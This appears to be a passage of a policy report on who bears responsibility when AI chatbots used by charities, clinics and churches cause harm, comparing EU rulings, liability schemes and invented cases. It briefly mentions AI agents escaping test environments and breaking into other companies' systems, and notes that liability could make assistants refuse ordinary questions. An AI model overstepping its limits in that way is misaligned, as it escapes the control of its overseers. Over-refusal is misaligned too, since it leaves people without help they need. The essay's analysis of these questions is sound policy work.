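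The Court held both Facebook and the company that ran the fan page responsible. Its press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), explains that the company helped decide how Facebook used the data, because it could choose what the statistics covered. But joint responsibility "does not necessarily imply equal responsibility", as quoted in 5RB's *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH*. Each party's share depends on what it does at each stage of processing the data.

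A party can be jointly responsible without seeing the data. Five weeks later the Court applied this to the Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, whose members took notes about the people they visited. The Court explained in *A religious community, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, is a controller* (2018) that the community shared responsibility because it organised and encouraged the preaching, whether or not it had access to the notes.

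By the same reasoning, a food bank that wrote a custom GPT's instructions and sent clients to it might be jointly responsible for their conversations, even though it cannot read them and did not choose OpenAI's data policy. The risk to clients is real, because OpenAI may use their conversations to train its models if they are on free or personal plans and have not opted out.

The comparison holds up well on the main point, which is that a platform and the organisation that chooses it each keep their own duties, and neither can escape them by pointing to the other. The GDPR also requires joint controllers to settle openly who does what. After the ruling, Facebook published standard terms accepting primary responsibility for the statistics on every page. German regulators considered the terms inadequate, but the terms still showed that a platform can take on a duty for millions of small organisations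 with one document.

The comparison is weaker on who can prevent the harm, because Wirtschaftsakademie could at least have posted a notice about the cookies, whereas a charity can't fix a faulty model by telling people about it. Joint responsibility also gave the company no new power over Facebook. The regulator addressed its order to the company, which could comply only by closing its page.

Some German courts have since taken a narrower view. In July 2025 the Cologne Administrative Court held that the federal government's press office was not jointly responsible with Meta for cookies on the government's Facebook page. According to the headline in *VG Köln* (2025), the office could neither set the parameters nor see the statistics. BfDI's *Fan page proceedings go into the next round* (2025) reports that the federal data protection commissioner has appealed. If the Cologne view prevails,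 it will help a clinic that uses an assistant exactly as supplied more than it helps a food bank that wrote its chatbot's instructions itself.

### From user vigilance to secure design

For years, cybersecurity advice consisted mostly of telling users to choose strong passwords and avoid suspicious links. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and agencies in several other countries urged manufacturers to take over more of the work by making products "secure by design". A small office would then be reasonably safe without changing any settings.

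The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns this idea into law for software and connected devices. Most of it applies from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer that learns of a severe incident, or of a flaw that attackers are already using, to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident.

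The manufacturer reports once, through a single EU platform. The national response team that receives the report normally shares it with its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on the market, so it applies to suppliers of older software too.

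Much of this would suit AI, because a warning based on one customer's bad experience can protect the others. According to Cass's chief executive, in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from Tessa that broke its guidelines. A similar duty for chatbots could have required Cass to investigate by a deadline and warn any other health organisations using the same software.

The Act would not have covered Tessa's advice. TechTarget points out that routine bugs don't count as actively exploited flaws, and nobody had attacked Tessa. The Act also largely leaves out software that companies supply purely as an online service, which includes many chatbots.

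Defining a reportable error would also be harder for AI. A security flaw is usually a flaw for every user, but a calorie target can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. A workable rule might require reports of injuries and of repeated answers of the kind the supplier had promised to prevent.

AI updates also call for more caution than security updates, which should nearly always be installed promptly. Tessa's trouble came with an upgrade, and a builder's thread on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), describes a fault that appeared after the company introduced GPT-5.6. Automatic AI updates therefore need to be tested first, with a way to return to the earlier version.

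### Charities, churches and hospitals that share the work

An umbrella organisation usually knows its members' clients better than a platform does, and it can pay for skills that none of its members could afford alone.

Citizens Advice, a network of British charities that gives free advice on matters such as debt and benefits, worked with government engineers to build Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for advisers from trusted sources. A supervisor checks each draft before the adviser uses it. The UK government reported in 2025 that, in a trial at six local offices covering about 1,000 calls, supervisors passed about 80 per cent of the drafts unchanged and advisers answered in roughly half the time. Some of the drafts they passed may still have been wrong, since reviewers often miss errors. But the local offices got a purpose-built system, with a check before the client hears the answer,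 without having to hire programmers.

Organisations that share AI services still have work to do. In 2023 NHS England began a £21 million programme to bring AI for reading chest scans to 66 hospital trusts, grouped into 12 imaging networks. Researchers at University College London found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after contracting should have ended, 23 of the trusts were still not using the tools on patients. The networks' shared expertise and dedicated project managers helped. The funding came to about £318,000 per trust, far more than a free clinic could raise.

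Public bodies can also match organisations with testers. In early 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up, paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation warned in its report that ready-made test questions often don't suit a particular use, and that subject experts have to help write better ones. The scheme was very small, but a test written for one welfare-benefits chatbot could be used for many others.

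The EU has spent more, though mostly on helping suppliers. TEF-Health, its testing facility for medical AI, has a budget of about €60 million over five years and mainly serves companies that develop products. That is sensible, because those companies can fix the problems the tests find. Clinics would gain much more if the companies had to publish their results in a form that let practice managers compare them.

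Gloo, a US company that sells technology to churches, published a benchmark in 2025 that put 1,229 questions to 28 AI models to see how well their answers supported human flourishing. The best model scored 72 out of 100, below Gloo's target of 90, and faith was among the weakest areas. Gloo sells AI products, so it isn't a neutral judge. It also tested general models, so its scores don't show whether a particular parish's chatbot would tell a frightened wife to return to a violent husband. A denomination could write test questions about such cases once and use them on every product its congregations are considering.

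Umbrella bodies could also read chatbot transcripts for their members. Tessa's researchers needed about ten hours a month for this, so one full-time reader working 150 hours a month could cover 15 chatbots with similar traffic. If the reader cost £45,000 a year, each charity would pay £3,000 a year. That is a lot for a small charity, but each member would pay much less if they all used the same chatbot and the reader checked a sample of the transcripts.

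Pooling records also helps detect bias. Ten clinics that each have 20 patients who speak little English would together have enough for a useful test, as long as they used the same tool, recorded its mistakes in the same way and could share the data lawfully.

The cheapest way for a shared service to help small deployers may be to bargain for them as a group. A supplier can ignore one charity that pays $600 a year, but 2,000 such charities together pay $1.2 million. Parish Buying, a Church of England service, already negotiates prices for things such as energy. A similar service for AI could insist on advance notice of changes, access to transcripts and an off switch.

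### Dependence, surveillance and blocked conversations

Giving platforms more responsibility would make small organisations even more dependent on a few companies. An article by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, summarised by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, found that AI supply chains increasingly rely on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Providers reserve the right to change or cancel services at will, while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when people use them. OpenAI, for example, is retiring custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 for many Enterprise customers, while other customers have to follow their own notices.

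Central control also spreads mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. A platform can limit such damage by releasing an update to a few customers first and keeping the old version available. A charity can protect itself a little by keeping a phone line open and by saving a copy of its chatbot's instructions and files outside the platform, which takes minutes.

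Monitoring is harder, because the conversations that most need checking are often the most private. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that the company uses automated systems to look for violations and that staff may review what those systems flag. Someone asking a refuge's chatbot how to leave home safely may not expect this. Platforms could reduce the intrusion by counting types of failure automatically, removing names before anyone reads a transcript, and deleting transcripts quickly. The deployer should tell clients plainly who might read their messages and offer another way to ask. A platform with no monitoring would be more private, but clients would have to discover its faults themselves.

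Over-blocking affects some charities much more than others. Microsoft's filter covers sexual material, violence and self-harm, which clients of a sexual health clinic or a refuge need to discuss. Stricter moderation in Copilot Studio may also mean fewer answers. The chatbots that disappeared from OpenAI's store after Rodriguez and colleagues' report included one that gave sexual guidance to teenagers. Such guidance could be harmful, but some youth charities provide it as part of their work. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* says that builders can appeal when the company restricts a chatbot, but can't edit or share it until the appeal ends. Platforms should offer reviewed settings for such charities, perhaps with an umbrella body vouching for them, and a blocked user should always see a phone number.

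In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a version of an argument that some platforms will make, that they only carry what others create. An anonymous user of Russmedia's Romanian marketplace had posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. According to the Court's *Data protection* (2025), the marketplace was a controller of the woman's data and could not rely on the EU's exemption for hosting companies. Before publication, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked who was posting them.

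The ruling concerns personal data, and Woods (2025) notes that some commentators doubt how far it extends to other situations. The ruling doesn't make a platform responsible for every bad answer a chatbot gives. But the conduit argument is weaker for an AI platform than it was for Russmedia, which hadn't written the advertisement. When a custom GPT gives dangerous advice, OpenAI's model wrote that advice, and most of the violations that Rodriguez and colleagues found also occurred without the builder's instructions. The argument is much stronger when the fault lies in what the builder supplied, because OpenAI can't know that a food bank uploaded last year's opening hours.

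## Proposals for dividing responsibility, tested on three organisations

Lawyers, economists, campaigners and AI companies have proposed several complete schemes for deciding who must prevent harm from AI and who must pay for it. Most of them were thinking of large companies or large disasters, and their schemes look rather different when applied to a charity, a clinic and a church.

### Three invented cases

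A kidney charity with three staff runs a helpline chatbot, which it tested before launch. One night the system provider switches the chatbot from scripted to generative answers without telling the charity. The next day the chatbot tells a man with advanced kidney disease that he can safely use a salt substitute. Many salt substitutes contain potassium, which his kidneys can't clear, and he goes to hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm. His losses come to £40,000. The charity has £15,000 to spare, and its insurance policy excludes AI.

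A clinic with two doctors uses a tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. A patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, but the draft leaves this out and the doctor signs it. Three weeks later the other doctor relies on the note and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The patient has an allergic reaction, and her losses come to £60,000. The clinic's malpractice insurance covers its doctors' mistakes.

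A congregation subscribes to a general AI assistant, and the pastor invites members to use it "for any question". The supplier's terms rule out crisis counselling. Late one night a suicidal member tells the assistant how he feels, and it advises him to pray and not to trouble anyone before Sunday. He tries to kill himself and survives, with injuries that cost him £100,000. The congregation has £20,000 to spare, and its insurance covers only counselling given by people.

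All three suppliers have enough money to pay. The results below assume that ordinary malpractice law applies, but they ignore existing product liability because it would hide the differences between the schemes.

### The schemes and their supporters

One scheme would give suppliers most of the duties, including testing, monitoring and announcing changes, and leave deployers with simple local tasks such as answering complaints. Suppliers would pay for harm if they breached their duties, and no contract could pass the cost to the deployer. This ban would extend the EU's product liability directive, which stops suppliers from limiting what they owe an injured person, and a Colorado rule that voids some indemnities.

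In 2025 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a scheme it had commissioned from Beatriz Botero Arcila, a professor at Sciences Po Law School. Arcila starts from the premise, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Liability Along Value Chain* (2025), that accidents often have several causes and that the opacity of AI makes them hard to untangle. Under the scheme, everyone in the supply chain who was at fault would normally share liability. Courts would ease the burden of proof or shift it to the companies, and give injured people better access to evidence. In some cases courts and regulators would apply a stricter rule, such as product liability.

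Supporters of strict liability would make AI companies pay for harm even if they had been careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, relies on an 1868 English case in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). In that case, the court held that anyone who keeps something likely to do harm if it escapes must pay for the damage its escape causes.

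Desai acknowledges that the modern American version of this rule does not cover activities in common use. It therefore suits an experimental AI agent that escapes from a company's test environment much better than a chatbot on a charity's website. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, was also writing about escaped agents, after OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, would apply strict liability only to catastrophes caused by the most powerful systems. Tsalidis was writing for the Future of Life Institute, whose earlier position (Fernandez, 2023) was much broader. It called for strict liability for general-purpose AI, and for a fault-based rule with a reversed burden of proof for other high-risk systems.

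The tests use a hypothetical new law that makes the supplier strictly liable for injuries its AI causes, because a narrower rule would not cover the three cases. The law would have to name the supplier. If it named the "operator" instead, and a court decided that the kidney charity was the operator, strict liability for an update the charity knew nothing about would bankrupt it.

A more modest approach keeps duties on deployers but adjusts them to what each deployer can do, above a minimum that applies to everyone. Colorado's draft rules do this for human review, and Finch and Butt want lighter procedures for small organisations. A panel organised by the trade association ACT | The App Association discussed how accountability should shift with each party's knowledge and ability to reduce the risk. In the tests, the minimum is to tell people about the AI, offer them a human contact and act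 on complaints.

Lawmakers could also ban high-stakes uses unless a qualified intermediary approves and monitors the system. For the kidney charity, the intermediary might be a hospital's kidney unit or an umbrella charity with its own testers. Sharma's related proposal in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) is to license the engineers who build commercial AI and have them develop standards for each field. This would put qualified people inside the supplier. They could improve the product, but they would not know a particular charity's clients.

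The last of these schemes makes deployers primarily responsible because they choose what the AI is used for. Reed and colleagues take a moderate version of this view, in which suppliers are also responsible for the risks they shape. *Humans are Still Responsible When AI Causes Damage* (Hulio, 2026) argues more generally that people are responsible because they chose an AI agent's tools, "defined its permissions and authorized its operation". Hulio, who runs an AI company, was writing about OpenAI, which had done all three. The kidney charity only authorised the chatbot's operation, while the system provider decided what the chatbot could do and then changed it. Hulio's argument therefore mainly supports holding the provider responsible.

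### Sceptics of broad liability

Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying strict liability to every AI harm, though it grants that the rule is tempting because it is hard to say how a self-driving car could be negligent or to prove that a neural network is defective.

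Another objection, made in *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should…*, is that it is unfair to make developers pay regardless of the precautions they took, because they cannot guarantee how a model will behave. But somebody has to bear the £40,000. If the company that earns money from the chatbot and can insure against such costs doesn't pay, the man who asked about salt will have to, and he had even less control over the answer.

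Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, fears that broad liability could halt software innovation. He also doubts that AI companies can avoid liability for much longer, and asks whether small businesses "with little or no technical expertise" should bear all the risk. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes that the supplier's and customer's AI systems negotiate a contract for each use. A supplier might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. Suppliers that took part would be immune from other claims for ordinary harms, and lawmakers could set minimum terms.

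An AI negotiator would help a charity that can't afford a lawyer, but it would not give the charity more bargaining power. A reader of Ball's essay raised a more serious problem, that an injured third party has no contract with the supplier. Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, but both sides could save money by leaving it out, so the minimum terms would have to require it.

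### The kidney charity's helpline

| Scheme | Who had to act? | Could they? | What does the man receive? | Would the service continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier duties | The provider, by testing and announcing the new version | Yes | £40,000 | Probably, at a higher price |
| Shared fault with eased proof | The provider | Yes | Probably £40,000, after a lawsuit | Probably, at a higher price |
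| Strict liability | The provider | Yes | £40,000 | Probably, at a higher price |
| Scaled deployer duties | The charity, by offering a human contact and acting on complaints | Yes, but this would not have stopped the answer | Nothing | Yes |
| Qualified intermediary | The intermediary, by approving each version | Only if the provider announced the change | Depends on the intermediary's liability and insurance | Only if the charity could find and afford one |
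| Deployer responsibility | The charity | No | At most £15,000 | Probably not |
| Contracts with a liability shield | Whoever the contract names | Yes, if it names the provider | Nothing, unless the contract covers clients | Yes |

Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, described a similar case to US senators. A company adapts a leading lab's model into a mental-health chatbot, the chatbot gives harmful advice, and it is unclear whether the company or the lab should be liable. He argued that openness helps to divide responsibility. In the kidney case, the provider's update history would show most of what a court needed to know.

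Suppose the provider has 400 similar customers, and an injury like this happens at one of them each year. If the provider pays, it can recover the cost by charging each customer another £100 a year. If the deployer pays, the average cost is the same, but one charity has to pay £40,000 at once. That charity probably closes, and the others may drop their chatbots out of fear. The charities could pool the risk through insurance, but the kidney charity's policy excludes it.

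Supplier duties, shared fault and strict liability give similar results here because the provider was plainly careless. If the provider had announced the upgrade and tested it with 5,000 sensible questions, none of which exposed the fault, it would probably owe the man nothing under supplier duties or shared fault, and he would bear the whole loss. Under strict liability, it would still have to compensate him. Anyone choosing between these schemes has to decide whether clients should bear the harm from faults that proper testing misses.

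### The clinic's missing allergy

| Scheme | Who had to act? | Could they? | What does the patient receive? | Would the service continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier duties | The supplier, by measuring what its notes leave out | Yes, though some omissions would remain | £60,000 from the supplier or the clinic's insurer | Yes |
| Shared fault with eased proof | The supplier and the doctor who signed | Yes, both | £60,000, with the cost shared | Yes |
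| Strict liability | The supplier | Yes, though some omissions would remain | £60,000 from the supplier | Yes, at a higher price |
| Scaled deployer duties | The doctor, by checking the allergies | Yes | £60,000 from the clinic's insurer | Yes |
| Qualified intermediary | The doctor, if medical training counts as a qualification | Yes | £60,000 from the clinic's insurer | Yes, unless the law also requires software expertise |
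| Deployer responsibility | The clinic | Yes | £60,000 from the clinic's insurer | Yes |
| Contracts with a liability shield | The doctor, and the supplier if the contract says so | Yes | £60,000 from the clinic's insurer | Yes |

The patient should recover her losses under every scheme, because the clinic is insured and the doctor had heard her mention the allergy. The choice of scheme has much more effect on whether the same thing happens to other patients.

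Suppose the tool drops an allergy once in 5,000 notes. The clinic writes about 11,000 notes a year, so it would have about two omissions and could easily blame them on bad luck. A supplier with 1,000 such clinics would have about 2,200, so it could find the pattern and add an allergy line that the doctor must fill in before signing. Sharing the cost gives the supplier a reason to look for such patterns and doctors a reason to keep checking.

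Shared fault depends on evidence, though. Charles (2026) warns in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* that when several automated systems contribute to a decision, nobody may have recorded what an injured person needs to prove carelessness. The same could happen with a single note-writing tool if it deletes its recordings to protect patients' privacy. The supplier could then say that the patient never mentioned an allergy. A court could presume that she had unless the supplier proved otherwise, but suppliers might respond by keeping recordings of every appointment. It would be better to keep each recording only until the patient has seen the note and had a chance to correct it.

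### The congregation's assistant

| Scheme | Who had to act? | Could they? | What does the member receive? | Would the service continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier duties | The supplier, by making the assistant respond safely to suicidal users | Yes, mostly | £100,000, if he proves that the advice led to his injuries | Yes |
| Shared fault with eased proof | The supplier and the congregation | Yes, each in part | More likely to receive £100,000, because the court eases the proof | Yes |
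| Strict liability | The supplier | Yes, mostly | £100,000, if he proves that the advice led to his injuries | Yes, but the assistant may refuse more questions |
| Scaled deployer duties | The congregation, by giving members a person to call | Yes | Nothing, if it did so | Yes |
| Qualified intermediary | Nobody, unless the law treats "any question" as a high-stakes use | No, unless a counsellor is available | Nothing, unless an intermediary is liable | No, if the ban applies |
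| Deployer responsibility | The congregation | It could give a number but not change the answer | At most £20,000, with the same proof | Probably not |
| Contracts with a liability shield | Whoever the contract names | Yes, if it names the supplier | Nothing, unless the contract covers members | Yes |

The hardest thing for the member to prove is that the assistant's advice led to what he did, since he was already suicidal when he asked. Under strict liability he would not have to prove carelessness, but he would still have to prove that link. Mozilla's scheme might therefore help him more, even though it sounds less demanding of suppliers.

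People in despair write to general assistants whether or not a church has invited them to, so the supplier can foresee such messages and prepare for them. It hardly matters that the supplier knew nothing about the congregation, though it will say so in its defence and will also say that its terms ruled out crisis counselling. Banning the church from using the assistant would achieve little, since the member could open the same assistant on his own phone.

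The pastor was also at fault for inviting "any question" without telling members who to call in a crisis. Telling them would have been free, which is a good argument for placing a minimum duty on every deployer, however small.

Strict liability could also make the assistant too cautious. A supplier that must pay for every injury may set it to answer any mention of grief with only a telephone number, which would be a poor response to a widow asking about a psalm.

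Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers no-fault schemes as another way to compensate people. A fund paid for by suppliers could compensate the member without a court deciding who was careless. It would still need a rule for deciding whether the AI contributed to his injuries. If every supplier paid the same amount, the fund would give them no reason to improve, so contributions should depend on each supplier's record.

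### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists how serious 24 kinds of AI risk were and who should deal with them. They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, and scored responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

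| Type of organisation or person | Responsibility, as Saeri and colleagues report it |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | Median of 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Median of 4–5 for most risks |
| Deployers | "Moderate to high" for many risks |
| Providers of computing power and data | "Moderate to high" in one passage, "comparatively low" in another |
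| Users | "At most 'moderate'" in one passage, "moderate to high" in another |
| Other people affected by AI | Median of 2–3 for most risks |

Experts also rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, at 4–5 for nearly every risk. One wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". This is good evidence that specialists want model developers and governments to take most of the responsibility, but much weaker evidence about how to divide the rest between a system provider and a small deployer.

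One reason is that the researchers defined deployers broadly enough to include both a bank and a parish. A church that uses an assistant without changing it would also fit their definition of a user. They grouped religious organisations with hotels, restaurants and hair salons in a sector that experts rated among the less vulnerable. Those ratings are little help in judging how a church's chatbot might harm a suicidal member.

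The study's definition of responsibility also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. The kidney charity contributed to the harm by offering the chatbot, but it could not have tested the new version. A middling score would hide the difference between contributing and being able to act, which matters most in the charity's case. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost.

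The experts may not be typical either. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited took part. The researchers suggest that experts who volunteer for such surveys may worry more about AI than other experts do.

Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that it concerns what is fair, so even a perfect sample would not fully resolve it. One dissenting expert compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law held the manufacturer more responsible for knife crime than the person who committed it, the manufacturer would eventually make only blunt knives. That is a sensible warning about deliberate misuse, but none of the three cases involved misuse. The man with kidney disease, for example, asked an ordinary question on a kidney charity's helpline.

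### The Singapore roundtable

AI Singapore, a national research programme, asked people from industry, government and universities how developers and deployers should share responsibility. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports several comparisons they used.

Participants considered whether an AI developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. A developer that makes significant design choices, and knows about flaws that others cannot see, resembles a component maker and should bear more liability. By this test, the supplier of the congregation's assistant is closer to a component maker, because it shaped how the assistant responds to people in distress. Participants also thought that openly available information about a model could reduce its developer's liability. That makes sense when the deployer has engineers, but it would be unfair to the kidney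 charity, which could not use a model's code.

They also compared developers to universities, which are not responsible for what their graduates do. The comparison works best for open-source models, which a developer may release and never touch again. It fits the kidney chatbot badly because, unlike a university, the chatbot's developer can change the model overnight and collects a fee every time it gives advice.

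Norhashim's report describes the uses and limits of both contracts and insurance without choosing a single scheme. It notes that developers are often best placed to fix faults that affect a whole system. The participants left open whether developers should have to keep monitoring their systems after release. In the case of the kidney chatbot, developers clearly should, because the provider changed it after release.

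The best evidence for making deployers responsible came from finance. Banks are directly liable for failures and biases in the AI they use, so they have negotiated specific terms with developers. Making deployers liable can therefore influence developers too, if the deployer is an important customer, which a bank is but the kidney charity is not.
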